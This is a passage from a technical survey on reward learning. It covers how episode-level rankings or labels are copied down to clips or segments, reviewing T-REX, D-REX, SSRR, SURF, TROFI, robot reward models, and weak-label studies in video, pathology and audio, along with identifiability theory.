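The +1 reward uses no information from rankings, yet it beat T-REX's best recording in five of the seven games where both results exist. The recordings came from weak players, so beating them is an easy test. T-REX also maps its learned scores to between 0 and 1 before training the agent, so every extra step earns some reward and staying alive matters more than usual.

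T-REX did better than the +1 reward in six of the seven games, so its rewards contained more than a bonus for survival. The clearest case among the games trained on clips is Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing. All the scores in the table come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well each method typically does.

Q*bert is another reason to be careful with game scores. The learned reward matched the true returns poorly, but the agent still found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings showed.

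### Hero, Pong and Enduro

The agent scored zero on Hero, where the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. T-REX also failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man when Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players, although it beat the best human recording in three other games. They noted that the failures involved mazes and several competing objectives. Crowley and colleagues, who worked on robot boats, expected clip comparisons to make little sense for such tasks. But nobody trained a reward model on full episodes of Hero for comparison, so the failure there could equally be due to the small number of recordings or the difficulty of exploring the maze.

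On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that ended in neither a clear win nor a clear loss, probably because all the recorded players lost. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a player who loses 21–15 plays a longer game than one who loses 21–0. Long games were therefore a sign of better play in these recordings, but they stop being one when a player starts to win. Event B in the ten-episode example similarly scored well because of the episodes it occurred in.

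Enduro is a racing game where players earn points by overtaking cars. A reward trained on short clips produced an agent that scored no points. Brown and colleagues then switched to full episodes, keeping only every third to sixth frame to save computation. The resulting agent scored 587, compared with 84 for the best recording.

This is the only comparison of clips and full episodes in the T-REX experiments, and the two versions also differed in other ways. The full-episode version used 2,000 pairs instead of 6,000 and a third as many training steps, and it skipped frames. It also didn't need the rule about start times, and the absence of that rule may have been part of the problem. An idle Enduro agent can prolong its episode indefinitely, so a reward that mainly tracked elapsed time could have led it to do nothing, as the +1 reward did.

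### Tests with wrong rankings

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with mistakes in the ranking. On Hopper, they repeatedly swapped neighbouring recordings in a list of nine, and the agent tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the 36 pairs. These swaps mostly misorder recordings of similar quality, whose clip labels are close to random anyway. In another test, they ranked the recordings by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

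For the human rankings in the table above, Brown and colleagues took the majority of six online workers' answers for each pair of episodes and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". The share of remaining labels that were correct ranged from 59% on Enduro to 88% on Breakout. The agent still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. It failed on Enduro, and Brown and colleagues blamed the labels for that failure.

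On Beam Rider, the agent scored slightly more with 37% of the rankings wrong than with all of them right. The +1 reward did even better, so the agent's success there hardly depended on the ranking. On Breakout, where the +1 reward scored only 69, the human labels were also the most accurate.

All these tests vary errors in the ranking of whole trajectories. None measures how often a clip's inherited label disagrees with the clip's own return, which can happen even when the ranking is perfect. If the flip rate on Hopper were 32%, the figure calculated earlier for 20 segments and a persistent quality share of 0.25, then random mistakes in 15% of the trajectory pairs would raise it to about 37%. The results at 15% therefore show that the method tolerated some added noise, but the total amount of noise is unknown. The simulator records the true reward at every step, so measuring the flip rate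 would have required no extra training. Li and colleagues also didn't measure inherited errors in the filter tests described earlier.

### Rankings made with random noise

In D-REX, Brown and colleagues trained an agent to imitate one or more recordings, then ranked its episodes by how much random noise they contained. For each Atari game, they used 20 episodes at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. They trained the reward as in T-REX. For the robot tasks, they trained each of three networks on 5,000 pairs of clips of up to 50 steps. For Atari, they used 40,000 pairs of clips of 50 to 200 frames, chosen according to the rule about start times.

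This design suits inherited labels unusually well. The chance of a random action stays the same throughout an episode, so differences in quality should persist from clip to clip, although one bad action can still ruin what follows. The researchers also discarded robot pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which removes many of the pairs closest in quality. D-REX even worked with clips on Enduro, where it scored 248 and the best recording scored 134. Short clips can therefore carry a usable signal in that game, at least when the ranked episodes differ a lot in quality.

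D-REX beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best recording scored 14. On HalfCheetah, its agent had an average return of 973, compared with 188 for the best recording. On Hopper, the returns were 2,072 and 1,168, but the agent's had a standard deviation of 1,574. Survival alone is a less likely explanation for these results than for those of T-REX, because the Atari recordings were better. An agent trained on the +1 survival reward beat the best recording in only three of seven Atari games, and it beat D-REX only on Pong.

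Brown and colleagues explain that features common in noisy episodes are probably bad and those common in clean episodes are probably good. This is the marginal association described earlier, and it has the same weakness. A harmless event that becomes rarer as noise increases will receive a high score, whatever its value.

The researchers ran into a related problem at the start of a game. The learned reward function often gave agents a small reward for staying alive, and some stayed on the start screen to collect it indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by adding four 500-step recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them below all the others. This worked because they knew that doing nothing was bad in these games.

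### Numbers in place of ranks

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* criticises D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Take three trajectories with true order 1, 2, 3 and hold the predicted returns of the best and worst, $R_1$ and $R_3$, fixed. The part of the pairwise loss that depends on the middle one is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(R_2-R_3)}\right)$$

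which is smallest when the two gaps are equal, so $R_2=(R_1+R_3)/2$. The middle trajectory gets the same return whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, even though 1% noise may barely affect performance.

The theorem assumes that each return can take any value, independently of the others. A real network gives similar states similar scores, which should keep the return at 1% noise close to the return with no noise. The objection also applies to any loss that uses only a ranking, including one computed on whole trajectories, so it isn't an argument against cutting episodes into clips.

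The paper's alternative, SSRR, estimates a return for each noise level. It first learns a rough reward from the demonstrations, scores the noisy trajectories with it, and fits an S-shaped curve of return against noise. It then trains a new reward to match the curve. In the experiments, clips of 50 to 500 steps received the length-based targets described earlier, so SSRR also copies trajectory-level labels down to clips.

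The researchers trained SSRR and D-REX on the same sets of noisy trajectories, generated in three ways. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, listing SSRR before D-REX. AIRL learns a reward and a policy together by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and Noisy-AIRL adds random actions during training.

| Task | Noisy-AIRL data | AIRL data | Imitation data, as in D-REX |
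|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 / 0.860 | 0.917 / 0.895 | 0.883 / 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 / 0.880 | 0.813 / 0.797 | −0.050 / −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 / 0.199 | 0.615 / 0.335 | 0.649 / 0.621 |

SSRR did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences were small on the data D-REX normally uses. Much of its advantage depends on how it generates trajectories. Agents trained with the full SSRR method also earned 76% to 110% more true reward than those trained with D-REX. The researchers used SSRR to teach a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis, but didn't run D-REX on that task.

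These correlations are computed over whole trajectories, so they don't show whether the reward ranks clips correctly. Even a trivial reward can correlate well. In the usual versions of Hopper and Ant, an episode ends when the robot gets into an unhealthy position, and the return grows almost in proportion to the episode's length. Any constant positive reward would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the return. To avoid this, the SSRR researchers switched off early endings for all methods.

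### Cropping clips that people have compared

Inherited labels should cause fewer errors when the segment is almost as long as the record that people judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) took pairs of labeled 60-step clips and copied each pair's label to shorter crops of those clips, each 45 to 55 consecutive steps long. The two crops in a pair had the same length but could start at different points. Park and colleagues reasoned that a person would probably keep the same preference after such a small change.

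The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the difference from T-REX. Even with no persistent quality, 50-step crops from two 60-step clips would rank the same way as the full clips about 87% of the time, compared with 57% for 50-step clips from 1,000-step trajectories.

Park and colleagues added cropping to PEBBLE, the standard method described earlier, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. A scripted teacher compared clips by their true reward. Cropping improved learning on a walking robot with 100 comparisons, on opening a window with 400 and on using a hammer with 10,000. It helped both alone and with SURF's other component, which trains on the model's own confident predictions for unlabelled clips. Each result is an average over five runs.

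They also varied the range of crop lengths on the walking task, from 2 steps either side of the middle length to 20 steps either side. Every setting did better than PEBBLE without crops, but 20 did slightly worse than 10. The extra errors may start to outweigh the benefit of extra variety at about that point, but one task isn't enough to locate it. Cropping adds no new judgments, so it probably helps by discouraging the network from memorising particular clips.

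### Ranking recorded play at a game company

In TROFI, Sestini and colleagues at Electronic Arts applied T-REX to stored recordings but dropped the rule about start times, so their partial trajectories begin at random points. The agent then learns from the scored recordings without further play. The researchers ranked the recordings by their true returns instead of using human judges.

TROFI was tested on 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping, with scores scaled so that an expert gets about 100. Its scores totaled 1,017, compared with 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 436 with a constant reward. A good score on these datasets therefore required an informative reward, unlike on Beam Rider.

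The total of 1,017 uses the best share of ranked recordings for each dataset. With the same share for every dataset, the total is 960 with all recordings ranked, 987 with half, 971 with a tenth and 963 with a twentieth. TROFI therefore came close to the true reward but did not beat it. Ranking a few recordings was often enough, since a twentieth can mean as few as 10 recordings for Hopper.

Sestini and colleagues also found that rescaling the true reward improved the agent on one HalfCheetah dataset, although rescaling should not change which behaviour is best. They think some rewards make it easier for the algorithm to estimate future returns. This makes it harder to compare reward models by the agent's score, because a reward model's scale can raise the score without the model being more accurate.

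To imitate human mistakes, researchers moved 20% of the ranked recordings to random positions. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in a 3D game. The game result is weak evidence that the method tolerates such mistakes, because a constant reward scored 33.1 there. The HalfCheetah result is stronger evidence, since a constant reward scored only 40.0, but the test covered only errors in the ranking of full recordings.

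TROFI scored a total of 128 on the robot-hand tasks from Adroit, compared with 707 for simple imitation. Training with the true reward gave a total of only 124, so these results are not evidence for or against inherited labels.

### Who has compared copying with not copying?

A fair test would train two reward models on the same rankings, one using clips and one using full trajectories, with everything else equal. None of these experiments makes this comparison using clips much shorter than the trajectories people judged.

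| Method | Length of the pieces | Cut from | Comparison with uncut records |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, robots | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | none |
| T-REX, Atari | 50–100 observations | full episodes | Enduro only, with other settings changed |
| D-REX, Atari | 50–200 frames | full episodes | none |
| SSRR | 50–500 steps | 1,000 steps | none |
| SURF | 45–55 steps | 60-step clips | three tasks, against uncut 50-step clips |
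| TROFI | partial trajectories | full recordings | none |

SURF comes closest, but its crops keep at least three quarters of each clip. The baseline, PEBBLE, also differs slightly because its teacher compared 50-step clips, while SURF's compared 60-step clips. Both methods selected their comparisons during training, so they did not learn from identical pairs.

The Enduro result favours full episodes, while the SURF result favours cropping. Both fit the flip-rate formula, which predicts that copying a judgment does little harm when the segment is slightly shorter than the original and more harm when it is much shorter. But two loosely controlled results are not enough to confirm that prediction. Ren and colleagues provide better evidence for numerical returns. Their method, which sums scores over 64 sampled steps, usually beat dividing the return equally among all steps. Their results don't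 show whether the same holds for rankings or for clips of consecutive steps.

### Robot reward models in 2026

Recent reward models for robots each cover many tasks and judge behaviour from video and a written instruction. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one such model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. The model has separate outputs for comparing two videos and for estimating progress at each frame.

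A label for a pair of videos directly trains only the model's comparison output. T-REX predicts the winner by adding up frame scores, but this model does not, so the label can affect its frame scores only through the network that both outputs share. This is a third option, besides copying the label to frames and requiring the summed frame scores to predict it.

Robometer still passes judgments down in two ways, the first of which is sampling. Liang and colleagues gave the model eight frames per video so that it couldn't use length as a sign of quality. During training, they took those frames from between a random start and end, so an excerpt can get the full video's label. If a robot carries a cup correctly and drops it at the last moment, an early excerpt may look as good as the expert's but still be labeled "worse".

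The second is through the progress labels. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets a progress of t/T, so every frame adds the same share of the final success, whether it shows a pause or a decisive grasp. This is the equal sharing described earlier. Liang and colleagues didn't extend this rule to failed attempts without progress labels, where progress may rise and fall. They used those attempts only in comparisons.

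They also created failures at known points by playing part of a successful video backwards. The reversed frames get falling progress labels, so the model learns from these examples which part of the video went wrong as well as which video is worse. Most ranked episodes don't include information about where the failure happened.

On average, Robometer ranked trajectories 14% better than earlier models, as measured by rank correlation, and was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. In robot learning tasks, its success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. Adding comparisons helped even when the training data contained only expert demonstrations. This supports using whole-video comparisons alongside equal shares, but Liang and colleagues did not test them against comparisons copied to short clips.

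*RoboReward* (2026) gives the reward only at the end of an episode in its robot trials, which avoids having to divide it among shorter segments. The trials trained a real robot arm on two tasks. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps, which makes a delayed reward easier to learn from. The paper's reward model closed much of the gap to rewards from a human labeller and clearly beat Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

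*TrustRoboReward* (2026) covers both scoring single videos and comparing two. In one of its examples, the robot is told to put an onion into a pot, but it puts an egg there and leaves the onion on the table. A model that recognises only the general action could reward this attempt, and every clip of the grasp and placement would look competent. The label such a clip deserves depends on the instruction as well as the movement.

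Progress scores, which rate how close a robot is to completing its task, order the frames of a successful attempt sensibly but become ambiguous once the robot leaves that path. *Dream2Reward* (2026) addresses this by learning from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, then comparing the robot's actual movement with that prediction. The method can therefore assess a single step without a judgment of the whole episode, but it needs demonstrations that show what a good next step looks like.

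## What happened when video, medical and audio labels were passed down to parts?

Programs that judge skill from video have used inherited labels in nearly the same way as T-REX, and researchers in this field have trained the same network with and without the copying step. *Who's Better?* (Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas, 2017) used videos of surgeons practising knots and stitches, and of people rolling pizza dough, drawing from a picture and moving beans with chopsticks. The researchers ranked the surgery videos by an expert's scores. For the other tasks, four online workers compared each pair of videos side by side, and the researchers ranked only the pairs on which all four agreed.

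### Copying a skill ranking to seven parts

Doughty and colleagues cut both videos in a pair into seven equal parts, then gave the pair's label to the two first parts, the two second parts and so on. This assumes that two people move through a task at a similar rate. If they do, matching the parts avoids the errors that come from comparing early clips with late ones.

When video A shows more skill than video B, the loss is

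$$\max\left(0,\;1-f(A)+f(B)\right)$$

where f is the network's score. The loss falls to zero once A leads by 1. Without copying, f averages the scores of three short snippets, one from each third of the video. With copying, all three snippets come from the same seventh. Both versions therefore train on small samples of footage, but without copying the samples span the whole video.

The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each version ordered correctly, combining one network for single frames with another for motion.

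| Task | No copying | Copied to seven parts | Copied, plus a loss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| Dough rolling | 78.5 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Drawing | 78.0 | 79.1 | 83.2 |
| Chopsticks | 68.8 | 68.8 | 71.5 |

Copying made almost no difference. The only visible gain was on drawing, which has just 247 ranked pairs, and it amounts to about one extra correct pair in each of the four test rounds. The motion network alone gained more, about two points on average, mostly on drawing.

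The last column shows the results when training also includes pairs of videos with similar skill and penalises the network for scoring them far apart. This helped in all four tasks, so knowing which videos were similar in skill improved the ranking more than copied labels did.

Doughty and colleagues also checked how much of a video the trained network needed. For surgery videos, accuracy came close to its peak after the first fifth of the snippets, and the last fifth seemed redundant. They suggest that the start of the task is harder and that novices improve as they repeat the same movements. If so, the final parts of two surgery videos may look alike, but copying the judgment about the whole videos to each part gives the final parts the same label as the first.

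### Attention to the revealing moments

In their next system, the same researchers stopped copying each video's label to its parts. In *The Pros and Cons*, Doughty, Mayol-Cuevas and Damen (2018) argue that some parts of a video show no difference in skill, and that in others the better performer overall does worse. When someone ties a tie, for example, crossing the ends and pushing one through the loop reveals much more about skill than draping the tie around the neck. They also stopped assuming that people perform the steps in the same order or at the same speed.

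Their new system applies the label only to the whole video and learns how much each segment should count. A pre-trained network turns each segment t into a list of features $x_t$. A small attention network gives the segment a weight $\alpha_t$, and a ranking function r scores the weighted sum:

$$s=r\left(\sum_t \alpha_t x_t\right)$$

Uniform pooling is the special case in which every segment has the same weight.

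Doughty and colleagues saw a problem with using one set of weights for every video. Mistakes reveal low skill, but they may never appear in a good video. Their rank-aware attention therefore has two modules, one for signs of high skill and one for signs of low skill. Each module must rank the two videos correctly, and must separate them more widely than uniform pooling does. A further loss pushes the modules apart. If A is the better video, it is

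$$\max\left(0,\;0.3-[s^+(A)-s^-(B)]+[u(A)-u(B)]\right)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores from the high-skill and low-skill modules and u is the score from uniform pooling. The loss disappears when the high-skill score of A exceeds the low-skill score of B by at least 0.3 more than the gap under uniform pooling. A video's final score is $s^++s^-$.

The researchers tested the system on the four earlier tasks and on 500 longer YouTube videos of people scrambling eggs, tying ties, applying eyeliner, braiding hair and folding origami. The figures are again percentages of correctly ordered pairs.

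| Method | Earlier tasks | YouTube tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copied labels (the earlier system) | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Last segment only | 76.8 | 61.0 |
| Uniform pooling | 78.8 | 73.6 |
| Plain attention | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Rank-aware attention | 80.3 | 81.2 |

The first row is a poor test of copying. The earlier system was also trained with the loss for ties, without which it averaged 73.9 on its four tasks, and it used an older image network than the new system. Uniform pooling beat the earlier system on the shorter videos and lost to it on the longer ones. We would expect the reverse if wrong copied labels were the main difference.

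Uniform pooling and both forms of attention use the same features, so they make a fairer comparison. Rank-aware attention beat uniform pooling by 1.5 points on the earlier tasks and 7.6 on the longer YouTube videos, where more of the footage is irrelevant. Plain attention did worse than uniform pooling on both. Learning which segments matter therefore helped only with more guidance from the training losses.

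Some of the chosen segments make sense, such as the hesitation and repetition that the low-skill module weighted most in the tie videos. In the egg videos, however, it also picked out segments that showed bread. Bread may have been common in the weaker cooks' videos, like event B in the ten-episode example, and attention trained on whole-video labels can't distinguish that from a sign of low skill. The accuracy figures cover only whole videos, because nobody had labelled the skill in each segment.

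### Slides that are mostly tumour

Pathologists face the same problem with microscope slides of tissue. A digital slide is too large for most networks, so researchers cut it into thousands of small tiles, but the diagnosis applies to the whole slide. In *Benchmarking weakly-supervised deep learning pipelines for whole slide classification in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Muti and colleagues (2022) compared three networks trained by copying each slide's label to its tiles with three multiple-instance methods. They trained on data from 2,980 patients and tested on patients from other institutions.

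The copied-label networks used up to 500 random tiles per slide and averaged the tile predictions to score a patient. One multiple-instance method scored a slide by its highest-scoring tile, and two others used attention. The table compares the multiple-instance methods with one of the copied-label networks, EfficientNet, on five tasks. Each figure is the chance that a method ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, the same measure Doran and Ray used. MSI is a fault in DNA repair that doctors consider when choosing a treatment, EBV is a virus, and BRAF and FGFR3 are genes that can carry mutations.

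| Cancer and condition | Copied labels | Highest tile | Attention (AttMIL) | Attention (CLAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal, MSI | 0.883 | 0.585 | 0.819 | 0.656 |
| Colorectal, BRAF | 0.808 | 0.611 | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Gastric, MSI | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.728 | 0.709 |
| Gastric, EBV | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| Bladder, FGFR3 | 0.772 | 0.597 | 0.673 | 0.632 |

Copied labels did best in four of the five tasks. In a sixth task, telling apart types of kidney cancer, all the methods did well.

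Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues think copying did little harm because their slides came from surgically removed tumours, which meant much of the tissue on each slide was tumour. The tissue around a tumour can also contain clues, so some labels that seem wrong would still be useful. They did not test tasks such as finding a few cancer cells in a lymph node, where nearly every tile of a positive slide would inherit the wrong label.

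The comparison also favoured copying because the copied-label networks adjusted their image features to the tissue, while the multiple-instance methods used fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs. The better scores could therefore come from the features rather than the labels. The ranking depends on the measure too. On BRAF, AttMIL scored 0.526 and the best copied-label network scored 0.36 when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more emphasis on finding rare positive cases without false alarms.

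Both approaches remain in use. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tests large networks pre-trained on tissue images, which should narrow the gap in features. When only the whole slide has a label, its method combines the features of all its patches into one description of the slide. It trains on individual patches only when the data include pixel-level markings of tissue types.

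*Deep learning and pathomics analyses predict prognosis of high-grade gliomas*, a study of brain tumours, still copies labels. Its researchers cut 80 slides into more than 12 million patches, about 150,000 per slide, and labelled each patch by whether the patient's tumour returned within a year. Pathologists also outlined the regions of interest, which can keep irrelevant tissue from inheriting the label.

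### Sounds that fill a fraction of the clip

Many sounds last only a moment. If a dog barks for one second of a ten-second clip, copying the label "dog" to every second mislabels nine of the ten seconds. Shah, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Weak Label Learning for Audio Events*, call the share of a recording that contains the labelled sound its label density, which is 0.1 in this case.

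*The Benefit of Temporally-Strong Labels in Audio Event Classification* (Hershey, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) is the best-controlled test of how much passing labels down to parts hurts a model. Annotators marked when each sound started and stopped in about 67,000 ten-second clips. The researchers then trained one network on these times and another on the same labels applied to the full ten seconds. The clips, annotators and network design were the same, so only the timing of the labels differed.

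They tested the networks on frames of about one second and on whole clips. The frame test included silent or unrelated moments from clips that contained the sound elsewhere. They measured performance with d′, which is how far apart the scores for correct and incorrect examples are. Higher is better.

| Training labels | One-second frames | Whole clips |
|---|---|---|
| 67,000 clips, labels spread over ten seconds | 0.88 | 0.82 |
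| 67,000 clips, exact times | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 1.8 million clips, whole-clip labels | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1.8 million clips, then a mix with spread labels | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 1.8 million clips, then a mix with exact times | 1.39 | 1.28 |

Exact times raised the probability that a correct example outscores an incorrect one from about 73% to 77% on the one-second frames, and also improved the scores for whole clips.

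A much larger set of imprecise labels still gave better results than the exact ones. It had about 27 times as many clips, and each clip added new sounds and a new judgment, which cutting more segments from old recordings does not. Most of the errors are also in one direction, because a clip rarely gets a label for a sound it doesn't contain. Yet even after training on 1.8 million clips, the network did better with exact times for under 4% of them than with labels spread across the whole of those same clips. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a large set of ranked episodes plus direct judgments of a few segments.

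#### Copying the label or pooling the scores

When no one has marked exact times, a network can pool its segment scores into one score for the recording, much as a whole-trajectory loss does, instead of copying the recording's label to every segment. Kumar and Raj (2017), in *Deep CNN Framework for Audio Event Recognition using Weakly Labeled Web Data*, tried both methods on ten city sounds, using recordings of up to about ten minutes and segments of about 1.5 seconds. The pooled version used the highest segment score as the recording's score.

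Pooling raised mean average precision from 0.614 to 0.737. This measure is 1 when every recording with a sound ranks above every recording without it. With training recordings collected automatically from YouTube, pooling raised it from 0.447 to 0.520. *Knowledge Transfer from Weakly Labeled Audio using Convolutional Neural Network* (Kumar, 2017) reports a similar advantage on clips of only ten seconds, where mean average precision across 527 sounds was 0.167 with copied labels and 0.213 with pooling.

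These are fairer tests than the one on tissue slides, because both methods learned their features from the same recordings. Low label density explains some of the results for individual sounds in Kumar and Raj's test. Car horns are brief, and pooling raised their average precision from 0.432 to 0.650. Street music tends to last a long time, and its score barely changed. But air conditioners also hum continuously, and their score doubled from 0.209 to 0.424. With the YouTube training set, copying did better than pooling on sirens and street music. The share of relevant segments therefore only partly predicts which method will do better.

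#### Longer recordings

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of clip length by extending ten-second training clips to 30 and 60 seconds with the surrounding footage. They kept the original labels and used the same test clips throughout. Mean average precision fell from 0.196 with ten-second clips to 0.172 with 30-second clips and 0.165 with 60-second clips. For the sound of chopping food, average precision fell from 0.285 to 0.064.

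Their network averaged its segment scores and compared the average with the label, so these losses occurred even though no label was copied to a segment. A longer recording makes it harder to tell which segment earned the label, whichever method researchers use. The extra audio can also contain sounds that the labels leave out. The drop between 30 and 60 seconds may be smaller partly because the training audio grew from about 60 hours for the original clips to 360 hours for the longest.

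### Finding highlights from video length

A highlight detector scores short segments, so it is more like a reward model than a program that ranks whole videos is. Xiong, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Less is More*, trained one on ten million Instagram videos without asking anyone to mark highlights. They assumed that people who post short videos select their material more carefully. They therefore labeled every two-second segment from a video of 8 to 15 seconds as better than any segment it was paired with from a video of 45 to 60 seconds.

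They compared this with a version in which a second network weights each pair. The weights in each group of eight pairs sum to one, so the network can give most of the weight to a few pairs and almost none to the rest. The table shows mean average precision on two sets of videos in which people had identified the important segments.

| Method | YouTube Highlights | TVSum |
|---|---|---|
| Every copied label counts equally | 0.425 | 0.400 |
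| Keep or drop each pair | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| Learned weights | 0.564 | 0.563 |

Copied labels did much worse here than in the skill experiments. On held-out videos, the network trained on copied labels ranked the segment from the shorter video higher in only 58.2% of pairs. This low figure shows that a two-second segment reveals little about its source video's length. The other 41.8% isn't a flip rate, because nobody knows the true order of those segments and the network makes its own mistakes.

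The figure rose to 87.2% when the learned weights were applied to the test pairs. This is weak evidence that the network found the correct labels, because training rewards it for giving weight to pairs that the detector already ranks in the expected order. For example, if short videos mostly came from newer phones, the network could learn to favour pairs with an obvious difference in image quality. The better match with human highlights is stronger evidence that the weights helped.

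Xiong and colleagues also trained the weighted version on YouTube videos, where "short" meant two to three minutes. On the five topics available in both collections, average precision fell from 0.542 with Instagram videos to 0.357 with YouTube videos. Surfing barely changed, scoring 0.651 with Instagram and 0.644 with YouTube. The researchers watched the surfing videos and found that the short ones did contain highlights more often than the long ones. They note that people use the two sites for different purposes, so length alone may not explain the drop in the other topics.

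### Good scores for the whole, wrong scores for the parts

Averaging over a whole recording can hide errors in its segments. If we add up the copied scores in the ten-episode example, where the worthless event B scored 0.8, we get these totals:

| Events in the episode | Sum of copied scores | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.4 | 1 |
| A only | 10.1 | 1 |
| B only | 9.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 9.6 | 0 |

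Every episode with a return of 1 ranks above every episode with a return of 0, so a test on whole episodes would miss the error in B's score.

The skill and tissue experiments show that copied labels can work well for ranking videos or diagnosing patients, but they provide little evidence about whether the score of a single part is right. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did compare maps of the tile scores in kidney cancer. The multiple-instance methods generally outlined the tumour more clearly, even though copied labels often gave better scores for the slide. For MSI in colorectal cancer, however, the multiple-instance methods gave their highest scores to tiles at the edge of the tissue, and fewer than half of those tiles clearly showed the expected signs of the condition.

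## Can a model infer each segment's share instead of copying the label?

A model can infer how much each segment contributes to an episode's return if different episodes contain different combinations of segment types. If the same types always occur together, the model can learn only their combined contribution from the returns, and something other than the data has to determine how to divide it.

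### Two segments and one total

Suppose a delivery robot's episodes have two segments each, and every segment shows either a delivery or a recharge. In the first episode, the robot delivers once and recharges once, for a return of 3. Many splits fit that return, such as 3 for the delivery and 0 for the recharge, 1.5 for each, or 10 and −7. In the second episode, the robot makes two deliveries for a return of 6, so a delivery must be worth 3 and a recharge 0. Giving every segment an equal share of its episode's return would instead produce an average label of 2.5 for deliveries and 1.5 for recharges.

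A million more episodes like the first would not have helped, because each one repeats the equation that a delivery plus a recharge equals 3. The returns determine every value only if they provide as many independent equations as there are kinds of segment. Episodes that nearly repeat the same equation also increase the number needed. If the counts of two kinds of segment have correlation c across episodes and the returns contain random errors, estimating either value takes 1/(1 − c²) times as many episodes as it would without the correlation. This factor is 5.3 at c = 0.9 and 50 at c = 0.99.

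Rankings contain less information than returns. If someone ranks the second episode above the first, we learn only that a delivery is worth more than a recharge. We have to estimate the size of the gap from how often people disagree or make mistakes, because the Bradley–Terry model converts those frequencies into score differences.

An unsettled division matters only if the agent can behave in ways that earn different returns under different divisions. If every possible episode contained as many deliveries as recharges, all the divisions would give the same returns. But if the robot can recharge all day, it will learn to do so when trained on a model that credits the 3 points to recharging. Other gaps in what we can learn are harmless. For example, comparing expected returns can't reveal how a random reward varies around its mean, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability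 in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that most uses of a reward need only the mean.

### Least squares from totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied an agent that sees only the total reward of each episode, along with the states it visited and the actions it took. Let each row of a matrix D count how often every state-action pair occurs in one episode, and let V be the list of returns. Their estimate of the rewards is

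$$\hat r=\left(D^\top D+\lambda I\right)^{-1}D^\top V$$

This is ordinary least squares with an extra term, λI, that pulls the rewards towards zero. They prove a bound on its error, which implies that with high probability the error in the value of any combination v of state-action pairs is at most

$$\ell\,\sqrt{v^\top\left(D^\top D+\lambda I\right)^{-1}v}$$

where ℓ grows very slowly with the number of episodes. To apply this to the robot, treat a delivery and a recharge as two state-action pairs and suppose we have n copies of the first episode. For a delivery plus a recharge, the square root is √(2/(2n + λ)), which shrinks as n grows. For a delivery minus a recharge, it is √(2/λ) however many episodes we collect. The estimate then splits the 3 points almost equally, but only because the extra term favours small values.

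Efroni and colleagues' agent can avoid this problem because it collects its own episodes. It adds a bonus or random noise to the estimated rewards, and the amount is larger for combinations it has rarely seen, which leads it to try new ones. Its total loss of reward relative to the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The best possible bound on this loss when the agent gets a reward after every step grows at the same rate. But with S states, A actions and T steps per episode, the bound for Efroni and colleagues' practical algorithm is worse by a factor of about S^{3/2}A√T, and they leave open how much of this is avoidable.

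### Are totals harder to learn from than step rewards?

A reward model trained on stored recordings can't ask for new combinations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined how much worse off it is with totals than with a reward for every step. They choose the reward function that best predicts the returns of n recorded episodes and then bound the error in its estimate of a policy's average return, J(π):

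$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ≲ leaves out a constant. C(π), which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a given state to how often the recordings contain that state and action together.

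A simpler argument would depend on the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be much larger. Suppose the recorded player chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded player did, so C(π) = 2. The ratio for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million, because the recorded player had a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of choosing the same 20 actions.

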